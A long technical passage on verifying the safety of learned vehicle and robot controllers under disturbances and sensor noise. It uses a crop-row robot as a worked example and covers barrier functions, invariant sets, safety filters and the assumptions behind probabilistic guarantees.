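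So and colleagues also show that a controller can keep the state inside the safe region if its push away from the edge, relative to the variance of the noise, grows at least roughly as fast as one divided by the remaining margin. Growth with one over the square root of the margin is too slow, even though it is also unlimited. A real vehicle gains little from this exception because its steering force is limited and it reacts only ten times a second, so one large push can carry it over the edge between two corrections.

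### The lateral-error example with Gaussian noise

Now let the push in the running example be Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 m, independent from one step to the next. This is a harsher assumption than D = 0.05 m, since about a third of the pushes exceed that bound. With the rule u = −0.2e, the error follows

e(next) = 0.8e + d

Once the robot has run for a while, the variance v of the error no longer changes from step to step, so v = 0.8² × v + 0.05². This gives v = 0.0025/0.36 = 0.0069 m², or a standard deviation of 0.083 m. The normal distribution gives the share of sampled steps on which the error exceeds any chosen limit.

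| Error exceeded | In standard deviations | Share of steps | Expected steps per row | Expected steps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 3.6 | 3.2 in 10,000 | 0.19 | 11 |
| 0.35 m | 4.2 | 2.7 in 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 m | 4.8 | 1.6 in a million | 0.00095 | 0.057 |

The robot thus breaks the strict limit in about 11 sampled steps an hour. Some of these steps are consecutive, so they form about nine separate excursions an hour.

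The probability of exceeding a limit at least once is no greater than the expected number of steps beyond it. With a tolerance of 0.1 m, the chance of exceeding 0.4 m in an hour is therefore at most about 5.7%. For the example criterion, which allows a tolerance of 0.05 m and a probability of 1% per row, the bound is 1.6%. Accounting for excursions that last several steps lowers the estimate to roughly 1.3%, which is still above the allowed 1%, so the robot fails.

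These long-run figures assume that the error has settled into its steady distribution, which takes about two seconds because the influence of the starting error shrinks by a fifth at each step. A robot that starts 0.2 m off the line spends on average about 0.016 steps beyond 0.3 m in its first second, five times the long-run figure. A tester who starts every run on the line, or discards the first seconds of each recording, would miss this increase.

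The figures also assume that the sideways pushes average to zero. A gentle slope that adds 0.02 m per step in one direction shifts the average error to 0.1 m and raises the number of steps per hour with an error beyond 0.3 m from 11 to about 295.

A walking robot on randomly rough ground can also go a long time without failing, but the probability that it has fallen tends to 1 over time. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) therefore compares designs by the average number of steps before a fall. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies this measure to learned walking controllers and gives the condition under which one average describes the whole system: the starting state must stop affecting the robot's motion long before the robot is likely to fail. The crop-row robot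 easily meets this condition for the 0.4 m limit, because the effect of its starting state fades in seconds and it exceeds the limit on average at most once in about 17 hours. An average time to failure is easy to misread as a safe period, but if the risk per step is constant, 63% of robots will have failed by that time.

### Chaining short guarantees

A proof or test for one row applies to a day's work only if each row ends in a state from which the next row is certified. Suppose the robot completes a row without a violation in at least 99% of cases from any starting error up to 0.2 m. It may finish the row 0.28 m off the line without a violation, then begin the next row from a position that no test covered. In the Gaussian example, the error exceeds 0.2 m on 1.6% of steps, which is more than the 1% allowed for violations.

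The claim has to include the end state. From any starting error up to 0.2 m, the robot must have at least a 99% probability of completing the row without a violation and finishing with an error of at most 0.2 m. The probability of completing n rows without a violation is then at least 0.99^n, or about 90% for ten rows.

That calculation is valid only if the 99% holds from every permitted starting state, not just on average over typical starts, because how the robot finishes one row determines where it starts the next. The assumptions about the pushes must also hold in each new row regardless of what happened in the last, and a wind that rises through the afternoon would violate this condition.

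If the robot can finish one row outside the starting conditions certified for the next, the operator can have it stop at the end of each row and realign itself to within 0.2 m. The test then has to cover the realignment too. The same reasoning applies when a car switches from one manoeuvre to another. A certified lane change should end with a position, heading, speed and gap from which the lane-keeping controller is certified. A car that arrives in the new lane 3 m behind a lorry may not meet that condition.

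### Choosing K

One manoeuvre is the natural horizon for finding faults, since a five-second lane change is only 50 steps and a tester can repeat it many times. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a controller, because a trip may contain dozens of lane changes plus the driving between them. A whole trip or row is closer to what a passenger or grower experiences, and the operator can check the vehicle at the end of each one before starting the next.

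Some claims need to last only until the vehicle reaches a safe stop. If a monitor detects a sensor failure within half a second and the robot then takes another half second to halt, K is 10 steps, counted from the failure. This works in a field, where standing still is usually safe. On a motorway, the vehicle may have to drive for hundreds of steps with a damaged sensor to reach the hard shoulder. A claim over the short horizon also does not cover how often such failures occur, so the safety case has to establish that rate separately.

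The service life matters to whoever is responsible for the total harm. A robot that works 1,000 hours a year for ten years runs 360 million control steps. To keep the chance of a serious violation over that life to 1%, the chance per hour can be at most about one in a million. Confirming a rate that low by road testing alone takes enormous distances. Even at that rate, about ten robots in a fleet of 1,000 would have a serious violation. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant over ten years, because tyres wear and cameras drift out of alignment.

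A workable approach is to test over the shortest period that ends in a checked state, and to calculate the allowed probability of failure in that period from the period over which people count the harm.

### Steps, hours and kilometres

For a controller that updates f times a second, in a vehicle travelling at v km/h,

steps per hour = 3,600 × f

steps per kilometre = 3,600 × f / v

A controller that updates ten times a second takes 360 steps per kilometre in a car at 100 km/h and 10,000 in a robot at 3.6 km/h. If the risk of an exit is one in a million per step, both have a 3.5% chance of an exit per hour, but the chance per kilometre is 0.036% for the car and 1% for the robot. Figures per kilometre therefore make faster vehicles look safer, and a car in a traffic jam can accumulate risk while covering almost no distance.

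Converting a risk per step to a risk per hour also requires the update rate. A risk of one in a million per step gives a risk of 3.5% per hour at ten updates a second and 6.9% at twenty. A tester has to recalculate the risk per step for the faster controller, though, because each push then acts for half as long.

To convert an allowed probability p₁ over K₁ steps to a different horizon K₂, the tester uses

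p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(K₂/K₁)

By this formula, 1% per hour corresponds to about 0.017% per one-minute row. The conversion is valid only if the risk per step is constant. If it varies, the tester has to convert each part of the drive separately and then combine the results. Suppose an hour's drive contains two minutes at junctions, with a risk of one in 100,000 per step, and 58 minutes on open road, with a risk of one in ten million per step. The risk for the hour is about 1.5%. Scaling up the open-road figure alone would give 0.36%, and scaling up the junction figure alone would give 30%.

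## Assumptions about disturbances and sensor noise

The tester's assumption about pushes alone changes the crop-row robot's result. If 0.05 m is a firm bound on the pushes, the robot never leaves its safe set. If 0.05 m is the standard deviation of Gaussian pushes, the robot exceeds its limit in about 11 steps an hour.

### What each assumption permits

A tester may assume that the disturbance has a known bound, a known distribution, or a known variance or tail limit, or may assume only that some recorded samples represent it. The table uses ten steps a second and applies each assumption to the same event, a push of more than 0.2 m.

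| What the tester assumes about the pushes | Pushes beyond 0.2 m per hour |
|---|---|
| None exceeds 0.05 m | 0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 m | 2.3 expected |
| Laplace (heavier tails), standard deviation 0.05 m | 126 expected |
| Tails within the standard Gaussian-type limit for 0.05 m | At most 24 expected |
| Mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 m, any shape | At most 2,250 expected |
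| 999 independent samples, none beyond 0.2 m | At most 108 expected, with 95% confidence |

**A known bound** D on the disturbance allows a safety claim that involves no probability and holds even if every push comes from the same side. But D has to be estimated, and an estimate based on test days can be too low. The force of a crosswind grows with the square of its speed, so a gust 50% faster than the strongest wind on those days pushes 2.25 times as hard. A generous D, however, can make the proof fail. At the limit the robot corrects by 0.06 m, so the proof fails with D = 0.061 m, however rarely such a push occurs. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, observe that methods built on a bound are inapplicable or overly cautious unless the range of the disturbance is finite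 and tightly known.

Wheel slip is hard to capture with a fixed bound because its effect depends on the steering command. If mud halves the effect of the steering, a robot at its limit commands a correction of 0.06 m and gets 0.03 m. In the formula e(next) = e + u + d, the missing 0.03 m counts as part of d, so an outward push of 0.05 m brings d to 0.08 m. On the centre line, where the robot hardly steers, the same mud has almost no effect. A tester who measures d while the robot runs straight will therefore set D too low. Road friction causes the same problem, since a car on ice can drive straight without trouble but loses grip when it brakes or swerves.

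**A known distribution** lets the tester calculate the exit probability over any number of steps, but the result can be wrong if the assumed tail is wrong. The Gaussian and Laplace rows in the table have the same standard deviation, yet their rates of large pushes differ by a factor of 55. Heavy tails are likely where conditions are mixed. For example, a field with firm soil and a few muddy patches produces many small pushes and some large ones, and the combined distribution is not Gaussian even if the distribution for each kind of soil is.

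**A known variance** is enough to derive a bound that holds for every distribution with that variance, but the bound is loose because it has to cover them all. Even this assumption can go wrong, because rare shocks hardly change the variance. Suppose that once in 10,000 steps a wheel drops into a rut and the robot lurches 0.3 m sideways, enough to carry it from the centre line to its sideways limit. Such shocks happen 3.6 times an hour but raise the standard deviation by less than a tenth of a millimetre. Assuming a limit on the tails would rule them out, but the tester would need a reason to believe that limit holds.

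### Bounds read off data

Most testers have only **samples from an unknown distribution**, and a later push can exceed the largest one recorded. Suppose a tester sets D to the largest of 999 independent samples. The next push is as likely as any of the others to be the largest of the 1,000, so it exceeds D with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or less if ties are possible. At ten steps a second, pushes would exceed D up to 36 times an hour on average. Few of them will take the robot past its limit, because it is usually near the line it is following, but each one breaks the assumption on which the proof rests. The samples also give no limit on how far a push can exceed D.

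The figure of 36 is an average over lucky and unlucky samples. Teuwen and colleagues use a standard rule for a claim with stated confidence. To show that the chance of an exceedance is at most δ, with a risk γ of being wrong, the tester needs more than

log γ / log(1 − δ)

independent samples. With γ = 5%, a rate of one exceedance an hour requires about 108,000 samples, or three hours of recording. A 1% chance of any exceedance in an hour requires 10.7 million samples, or about 300 hours.

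Teuwen and colleagues built a safety filter that estimates the relevant quantile of the disturbance from samples, and tested it over 20 steps in a corridor simulation like that of Mestres, Werner and colleagues. With two heavy-tailed distributions and an allowed exit probability of 10%, the observed exit rate rose towards 10% as the sample grew. A separate comparison, also at 10%, used Gaussian noise unknown to the filters and 108,430 samples, so that all three competing methods could run. Teuwen and colleagues' filter had an exit rate of 3.8%, while one of the others had no exits in 500 runs because it was much more cautious. All these samples were independent by construction, whereas the pushes a robot records ten times a second are not.

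### Disturbances that persist

A slope pushes a robot downhill for as long as the robot is on it. A crosswind on a bridge lasts for seconds, and a muddy strip 3 m wide affects 30 consecutive steps of a robot moving at 1 m/s. The usual simple model gives successive pushes a correlation ρ that decays geometrically, so with ρ = 0.9 the correlation is 0.81 after two steps and 0.73 after three. Over a long run, the variance of the sum of the pushes is then

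(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) = 19

times what it would be if they were independent. Over only ten steps the factor is already about 7.

The control rule u = −0.2e removes part of this effect by correcting a fifth of the error at each step, but the variance of the error still grows by a factor of 6.1, and its standard deviation rises from 0.083 m to 0.207 m. The share of steps with an error beyond 0.3 m rises from 0.03% to about 15%. A histogram of the individual pushes would look the same in both cases, so a tester who checks only their distribution would miss the cause.

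Correlation also weakens the evidence. The robot records 999 pushes in 100 seconds, but with ρ = 0.9 they give an estimate of the average push only as precise as about 53 independent pushes would. If the wind holds steady throughout the recording, more samples from that afternoon add very little, and the tester has to record on other days and in other rows. A proof that relies on a bound on the pushes needs no such correction if the bound holds, because it already allows every push to act in the worst direction.

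### How sensor noise differs from a push

A disturbance moves the vehicle, and the next reading shows the movement. Sensor noise n changes the command without appearing in the reading as an error. In the running example the controller computes u = −0.2(e + n), so

e(next) = 0.8e − 0.2n + d

If the sensor noise n is independent from step to step with a standard deviation of 5 cm, it adds a position error with a standard deviation of 1.7 cm, because the controller responds to a fifth of each reading and the errors partly cancel. If the correlation between consecutive steps is 0.9, the standard deviation of the position error is 4.1 cm. A constant offset of 5 cm in the readings shifts the robot by 5 cm.

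For the worst case, let N be the largest sensor error. Once the robot is within 5D + N of the line, it stays within that distance, provided the network follows the rule that far out. With D = 0.05 m, the robot still meets the strict limit of 0.3 m if N is at most 0.05 m, but it can be up to 0.35 m from the line if N is 0.1 m.

The assumptions should also cover timing errors. A car travelling at 20 m/s that detects an obstacle half a second late has 10 m less room to stop. Much shorter delays can matter to a fast system. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays (2020)* simulated a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, with noisy sensors and a standard safety filter. The Segway stayed within 0.5 m of a fixed point when the filter ran at 40 Hz, but not when it ran at 20 Hz or when commands took effect 30 ms late.

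### Why perception errors come in runs

Errors in a camera-based position estimate come from features of the scene, such as low sun, a shadow across the row, or weeds that look like the crop. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so the network makes almost the same error on both. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 1 in 100,000. If they are caused by glare that lasts several seconds, one miss is very likely to be followed by four more, and the probability of five in a row can be close to 10%.

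Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, treat the error as a fixed but unknown function of the state. They also model how it depends on the training data:

error ≤ Lγ + σ / √m

Here m is the number of training examples within distance γ of the current state, L measures how quickly the correct answer changes with the state, and σ reflects the noise in the training labels. The second term is five times larger with 4 nearby examples than with 100. The bound is loosest where examples are scarce, as they often are near the edge of the safe set. Dean and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data most densely where the safety condition tolerates the least error.

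### Measurement-robust barrier functions

A barrier function is a function of the state whose behaviour over time shows that the vehicle stays in the safe set. A standard filter uses the margin h and allows it to shrink only at a rate that falls to zero at the edge:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. If α(h) equals h per second, a vehicle with a margin of 0.1 m may drift outwards at no more than 0.1 m/s. The filter has to evaluate this condition at the estimated state. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulates the dangerous case, in which the estimate lies deeper inside the safe set than the true state, and the standard filter lets the vehicle leave.

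Dean and colleagues subtract an allowance for the error:

rate of change of h − N(A + B|u|) ≥ −α(h)

The rate and α(h) are still evaluated at the estimated state. A and B measure how fast the terms of the condition can change between neighbouring states. The allowance grows with the size of the command because an error in the estimate has a larger effect when the command is strong. If the condition holds with the allowance, the ordinary condition holds at every true state consistent with the measurement. In the example above, with an estimated margin of 0.1 m and N = 0.05 m, the permitted outward speed falls from 0.1 m/s to 0.05 m/s.

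The test used a simulated Segway whose pitch angle and pitch rate had to stay within limits. In one trial, a learning method without a neural network estimated position and pitch from camera images after training on 800 labelled examples. The true state left the safe set under the standard filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2.

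*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reported the first hardware test. A Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from its origin, using a camera to estimate its position. Under the standard filter, the estimated position stayed inside the limit while the true one crossed it after 6.7 seconds. Under the robust filter, both stayed inside. The experiment shows that the failure happens on a real machine, but it covers only one simple manoeuvre. The error bound of 0.4 m came from recorded data and, like any bound taken from samples, may miss larger errors. The team also estimated some of the constants that set the allowance by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest change found.

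The theory of Dean and colleagues assumes bounded errors and leaves random noise to later work. It also assumes that a single measurement can in principle determine the state. An image in which a van hides a pedestrian violates that assumption, because the image would look the same if nobody were there.

### Learning the disturbance from data

A single disturbance bound or variance for the whole field is too large for firm soil and too small for mud. In *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict a separate disturbance distribution for each state. The training data are residuals, the actual next state minus the vehicle model's prediction. The safety filter uses the predicted mean and covariance to set its margin.

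In a simulated system with two state variables and a disturbance that varied with position, the network learned both mean and covariance accurately from about three minutes of data at 100 Hz. A diffusion model was similarly accurate but nearly a hundred times slower. The filter also ran at 100 Hz on a quadrotor carrying a hanging load that the vehicle model left out, and the quadrotor reportedly flew less cautiously than a worst-case bound would allow.

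The probability guarantee holds only if the predicted mean and covariance are right, and good average accuracy does not show that they are right in every state. A hanging load adds another problem because its swing carries over from one step to the next, while the method predicts each residual only from the drone's current state. Some correlation between steps probably remains, and the tester would have to check for it.

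### Foot contact and perception dropouts

Walking robots are a particularly hard case for these noise models. *SafeMind* (Zhang, Shu and Mo, 2026) describes a safety filter for four-legged robots that represents disturbances as continuous Gaussian noise. The filter estimates the noise covariance by adding the disagreement among several learned models of the motion to a network's prediction of the noise from sensors and terrain. In ablation tests, removing the margin for uncertainty raised the share of steps with a violation from 0.58% to 5.92%.

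They caution that contact shocks and perception dropouts temporarily break the nominal noise model. The probability statement therefore applies within a phase of steady contact, and is a design target rather than an unconditional guarantee. For example, if continuous noise changes the speed with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m/s over one second, the standard deviation over one 5 ms step of a 200 Hz controller is only about 0.007 m/s. If a foot strikes a stone and the speed changes by 0.1 m/s within that step, the change is about 14 standard deviations, which the model treats as practically impossible.

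Zhang and colleagues also tested sudden shocks: pushes of 50 N, a collapse of friction, a 300 ms loss of perception and a 10 cm drop. They report no outright failure in 200 episodes of each. But the safety margin was negative on 1.07% to 2.38% of steps, and friction collapse was the worst case. These negative margins contradict their remark that the robot absorbed the shocks without leaving the safe set. The episodes must have been mostly simulated, since the paper reports just over 120 hardware runs in total.

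### Checks for the test report

The starting point is a record of residuals, which for the crop-row robot are e(next) − e − u, with e taken from the independent reference. Each residual includes the reference's noise from both positions. If that noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm and is independent from sample to sample, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 cm to the residuals. It also introduces a negative correlation between successive residuals, which can hide a real positive one. The report should therefore include the reference's accuracy.

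Plotting the residuals against time, location, speed, command and margin shows patterns that a single variance does not. Residuals that grow with the steering command suggest slip. If residuals are larger near the limit, data from the middle of the row understate the risk.

A tail test compares the number of large residuals with the number that the assumed distribution predicts. For an hour of data at ten steps a second, a Gaussian distribution predicts about 97 residuals beyond three standard deviations and two beyond four. A Laplace distribution predicts about 517 and 126, so an hour of data is easily enough to distinguish the two, but it cannot confirm a claim about pushes that occur once in a thousand hours.

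The tester calculates the correlation between each residual and the one before it, the one two steps before it, and so on. For 36,000 independent residuals, nearly all of these correlations should lie between about −0.01 and 0.01. The same calculation on the squared residuals detects whether large pushes cluster together, as they do in gusty periods, even when their directions are random. The tester should also run both tests on sensor errors, separately for each kind of light, weather and crop stage, and report the longest run of missed or late detections alongside their overall rate.

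A fair check of any bound or distribution requires data from days that were not used to set it. Splitting one afternoon's data into alternate minutes would put the same wind and soil in both halves.

The robot has to keep recording residuals in operation, because the disturbances may change after the test. Each time a residual exceeds D, the robot should log its size, the place, the speed and the margin, along with the total hours driven so that the operator can calculate the hourly rate. If the tester set D from 999 samples, about 36 exceedances an hour are no surprise, but 400 would mean that the samples did not represent the field. The operator should decide in advance what exceedance rate will make the robot stop work. The log must survive a power failure or a crash, or it will lack the largest disturbances.

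## Invariant sets and safety filters under bounded disturbances

A set of states is robustly forward invariant if, from any state in the set, every disturbance of size at most D leaves the system in the set at the next step. By checking this one-step condition, a tester can support the claim that a system starting in the set will stay there for all future time, provided no disturbance ever exceeds D. The proof assumes this bound, so its conclusion may be false if D is too low.

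### The barrier condition

A barrier function reduces this check on a set to a check on one number. In discrete time, the margin function h is a barrier function if every state in the safe set and every permitted push satisfy

h(next) ≥ αh

for some fixed α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, the margin can shrink by at most a fifth per step. After k steps it is still at least α^k times its starting value, which is never negative. The vehicle may creep towards the limit, but it cannot cross it.

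Staying in the safe set requires only the weakest version of the condition, α = 0, which lets the vehicle use up its whole margin in one step. A larger α slows the approach to the limit. If the condition also holds outside the safe set, it guarantees recovery, because each step reduces the violation depth to at most α times its previous value. The continuous-time condition from the Segway experiments limits the rate of change of h. If h may decrease at a rate of up to h per second, the corresponding α is about 0.9 at ten steps a second.

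For the crop-row robot, the rule u = −0.2e and a push of at most D give an error of at most 0.8|e| + D after one step. Since h = 0.3 − |e|, this means

h(next) ≥ 0.8h + 0.06 − D

On the dry field, D is 0.05 m and the right-hand side is 0.8h + 0.01, so the barrier condition holds with α = 0.8 and a margin of 0.01 m. If the robot starts at the limit and every push is outward and as large as possible, its error still shrinks towards 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 m, where the correction balances the push.

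On the wet field, D is 0.08 m and the right-hand side becomes 0.8h − 0.02, so the condition fails near the limit. The balance point is now 0.08/0.2 = 0.40 m, a violation of at most 0.10 m. Adding 0.1 to both sides of the inequality gives

h(next) + 0.1 ≥ 0.8(h + 0.1)

So h + 0.1 is a barrier function for a safe set that is 0.1 m wider on each side. This is why the robot passes with ε = 0.1 m on the wet field, provided the network follows its rule out to 0.40 m.

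### Input-to-state safety

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, turned this pattern into a general definition. They enlarge the safe set to all states where

h(x) + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0

Here ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches, and γ is a function that starts at zero and increases. The original set is input-to-state safe if the enlarged set is forward invariant for every disturbance up to some maximum size. Without a disturbance the two sets coincide. For the crop-row robot, the violation depth is at most 5D − 0.3 once D exceeds 0.06 m, so each extra centimetre of push raises this bound by 5 cm.

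The matching barrier condition, in continuous time, lets the disturbance weaken the ordinary one by an amount ι that grows with its size:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h) − ι(‖d‖)

In this formula α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, as in the Segway filter. Kolathaya and Ames prove the result by checking only the edge of the enlarged set, where h = −γ. There h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and pushes the state back. They choose γ to make this term exactly offset the disturbance term ι, so h cannot fall any further. If α(h) = λh, the enlargement is ι/λ, so doubling the recovery rate λ halves the possible violation.

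A controller that is safe without disturbances may have no such bound. In one of Kolathaya and Ames's examples, a single number x must stay at or below 2 and changes at the rate −x + x²u. The command u = 0 is safe without disturbances because x decays towards zero. But if a disturbance of 1 is added to the command when x = 2, the rate becomes −2 + 4 = 2, and x grows without limit. The command u = −x² makes the system input-to-state safe, and the theorem then bounds x by 2.25 for disturbances up to 1. This bound is cautious, because even with the full disturbance the rate at x = 2 is −14, so x falls.

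The maximum size in the definition matters because real steering can correct only a limited amount per step. Suppose the robot's steering can correct by at most 0.07 m per step and reaches this limit 0.35 m from the line. From there, a steady push of 0.08 m per step moves the robot outwards by 0.01 m per step indefinitely, so neither the 0.40 m bound nor any larger bound holds.

The definition also assumes that the disturbance enters through the same channel as the command, as in the one-number example, where u and d add together. In a car, a side wind can act on the body in ways that no steering angle cancels exactly, so a tester needs a different barrier condition for that part of the disturbance.

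### A tunable version and a simulated truck

The method makes a safe controller robust by adding a term to its command that pushes toward larger h. This extra push is proportional to 1/s, where s is a positive number. (The literature writes s as ε, but here ε means the tolerance.) If the ordinary condition uses α(h) = h, a disturbance of size δ enlarges the safe set by sδ²/4. Halving s halves the enlargement but doubles the extra push, which acts even when the vehicle is far from any limit.

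In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) let s depend on the margin h. They make s small near the limit, where the vehicle needs strong protection, and large deep inside the safe set, where the extra push would only degrade driving. They prove that an enlarged set remains forward invariant if s never decreases as h grows and some smoothness conditions hold.

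They applied the method to a heavy truck that follows another vehicle. The margin was the gap minus a safe distance that depended on both vehicles' speeds. The design model set the truck's acceleration equal to the command plus a disturbance, which represented air drag, rolling resistance, the engine and gearbox, and delays. The test used a much more detailed truck simulator and a recorded emergency stop in city traffic, in which the vehicle ahead braked from 15 m/s to a standstill at up to 8 m/s².

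The original controller avoided a collision but left the safe set, as its margin went negative. The non-tunable version with s = 2.5 also left the safe set. With s = 1.5, it stayed in the set but kept a longer gap even at constant speed, which Alan and colleagues expect would invite other drivers to cut in. The tunable version stayed in the set without the long gap.

This was one simulated braking event, and tests on a real truck were still to come. The theorem also sets no limit on the command, whereas the truck can brake at no more than 6 m/s². Alan and colleagues accounted for this limit when choosing the safe distance, but not in the invariance proof.

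For a designer who cannot accept any violation, Alan and colleagues suggest starting from a smaller set whose enlargement still fits inside the true limit. This works only if the controller uses the smaller set to choose its actions. If a vendor submits a finished network that follows u = −0.2e, a tester who uses 0.2 m instead of 0.3 m in the analysis does not change the robot's behavior, and the robot can still reach 0.40 m on the wet field.

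### Checking a network against a given set

A formula for the controller made the one-step check easy. For a trained network, the tester has to show that its actual outputs meet the condition everywhere in the set. On the dry field, the crop-row robot stays within 0.3 m if

|e + u| ≤ 0.25 for every e from −0.3 to 0.3

This constrains the network's output for each input and involves no later steps, so it suits network verifiers. A network that corrects by only 0.02 m at the limit fails the check, and a verifier would return e = 0.3 as a counterexample.

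Finding a suitable set takes more work for a car. The main disturbance in lane keeping is road curvature. If the analysis lets the curvature change in the worst possible way at every step, it covers roads that nobody would build, and the verifier reports failures that cannot happen. But a car senses the road some distance ahead, so the next part of the disturbance is known in advance. Researchers used this preview to compute a controlled invariant set under realistic conditions. If the car starts inside such a set, some controller can always keep it there. The researchers then expressed safety as input–output constraints on the network.

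In a lane-keeping case study, this method falsified three neural controllers within minutes, and it can find counterexamples even when a network performs as well as model predictive control in normal use. The preview also reduced false alarms. A counterexample proves only that the network can take the car out of the set in one step. If the computed set is smaller than the largest possible one, a good command at the next step might still keep the car in its lane.

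### Learning the set

If no suitable set is known, a second network can learn a barrier function from data. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, did this for a neural path-following controller that they had trained by reinforcement learning. They labelled the states that the controller visited as safe and generated unsafe examples around them. The second network learned a function that is positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones. Training also penalised the function for falling too quickly as the vehicle moved from a safe state.

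To check the result, they divided the region around the function's zero level into small cells. In each cell, they bounded the slope of the learned function with a network-verification method and estimated the vehicle's motion from simulated steps. A cell passed if the bound and the estimate together showed that the function must rise throughout the cell, so that the vehicle moves back inside the boundary. They added states that violated this condition to the training data. In the simulator with tyre slip, more than half of the boundary initially failed.

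| Simulator | Target speed | Inputs to the barrier function | Retraining rounds | Boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vehicle model without tyre slip | 30 m/s | All three states | 50 | 99.05% |
| Vehicle model with tyre slip | 10 m/s | Distance and angle error only | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS racing simulator | 20 m/s | Distance and angle error only | 587 | 91.14% |

Qin and colleagues call the result an almost-barrier function because the vehicle may still escape through the uncertified part of the boundary. The percentages are shares of the boundary, not probabilities of escape. More runs could leave through a gap of 1% than through one of 14% if the controller tends to steer towards the smaller gap and away from the larger one. Qin and colleagues propose a monitor that alerts a human driver when the vehicle could reach a gap within 50 steps on the worst permitted curves.

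Even the certified part depends on several assumptions. The model has no disturbance term. The check estimates the vehicle's motion from samples and assumes it changes smoothly between them. In the two harder simulators, the barrier function ignores speed and rotation, so the researchers filled in the missing values from the nearest recorded state. The safe set describes where the controller usually drives rather than the width of a lane, so a tester would still have to show that it fits inside the lane. The network's own trajectories shaped this set, and unsurprisingly, two conventional controllers left it more often than the network did.

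### Training the network to fit the set

The developer can also fix the set first and train the network until the set becomes invariant. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) does this with polytopes, which are regions with flat faces. The method calculates bounds on the vehicle's motion at every face. If these bounds rule out outward motion through every face, no trajectory can leave the polytope. Training applies a penalty whenever this check fails and stops when it passes.

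The shape of the polytope matters because of inertia. If a vehicle's position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1, the allowed region is a box. This box cannot be invariant, because a vehicle at position 1 with velocity 1 moves further out whatever force the controller applies. Harapanahalli and Coogan cut off the corners where this happens by also requiring the sum of position and velocity to stay between −1 and 1, so a vehicle at position 1 can no longer be moving outwards. The trimmed region is invariant when the controller applies a force of −2 times the position minus 3 times the velocity.

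In their larger experiment, Harapanahalli and Coogan trained one shared network to control a platoon of vehicles. The biggest platoon had 28 vehicles and 56 state variables, and the whole procedure took about 25 minutes. The benchmarks of Akinwande and colleagues had far fewer variables, 12, but each vehicle in the platoon had a very simple model and the two methods prove different things. In a second experiment, on a Segway model with three variables, Harapanahalli and Coogan's method took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 seconds for a rival method, FI-ODE. But the region it certified had only about a hundredth of the volume of FI-ODE's, so the guarantee covers far fewer starting states. They suspect their region is smaller because their polytope stays fixed during training, while FI-ODE can shape its region.

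In the platoon experiment, each vehicle's acceleration could differ from the commanded value by up to 10%, and in the Segway experiment, each physical parameter of the model could be wrong by up to 2%. Neither experiment included a gust that moves the vehicle while the controller commands nothing, although the theorem allows for bounded disturbances in general. An assessor who receives such a network can repeat the final check without repeating the training. A pass is a proof for the stated model, but a fail is inconclusive because the calculated bounds may be too loose.

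### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the network unchanged and checks each command before it reaches the motors. If the command satisfies the barrier condition for every disturbance within the assumed bound, the filter passes it on. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest command that does. For a vehicle with several motors, "nearest" usually means the smallest sum of squared changes, so the software solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every step.

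On the wet field, the filter has to choose u so that

0.3 − |e + u| − 0.08 ≥ α(0.3 − |e|)

The table shows the correction that the network makes on its own and the correction after filtering, for two values of α.

| Distance from the line | Network alone | With filter, α = 0 | With filter, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.020 m | 0.020 m | 0.020 m |
| 0.20 m | 0.040 m | 0.040 m | 0.050 m |
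| 0.28 m | 0.056 m | 0.060 m | 0.074 m |
| 0.30 m | 0.060 m | 0.080 m | 0.080 m |

With either setting, the filter keeps the robot within 0.3 m of the line, whereas the network alone can let it reach 0.40 m. With α = 0, the filter acts only when the robot is more than 0.275 m from the line. With α = 0.7, it acts beyond 0.10 m and intervenes more gently but more often.

Because the proof covers any command the network might produce, the tester no longer has to analyse the network. The developer can replace the network without redoing the safety proof, but must still test whether the new one can do its task under the filter. The proof certifies the filter, together with its vehicle model, disturbance bound and sensors.

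Sensor error matters here for the same reason as in the Segway experiments. If the robot is 0.30 m from the line but the sensor reads 0.25 m, the network corrects by only 0.05 m. The filter with α = 0 accepts this correction, and a full push then carries the robot to 0.33 m. The filter must therefore allow for the largest sensor error.

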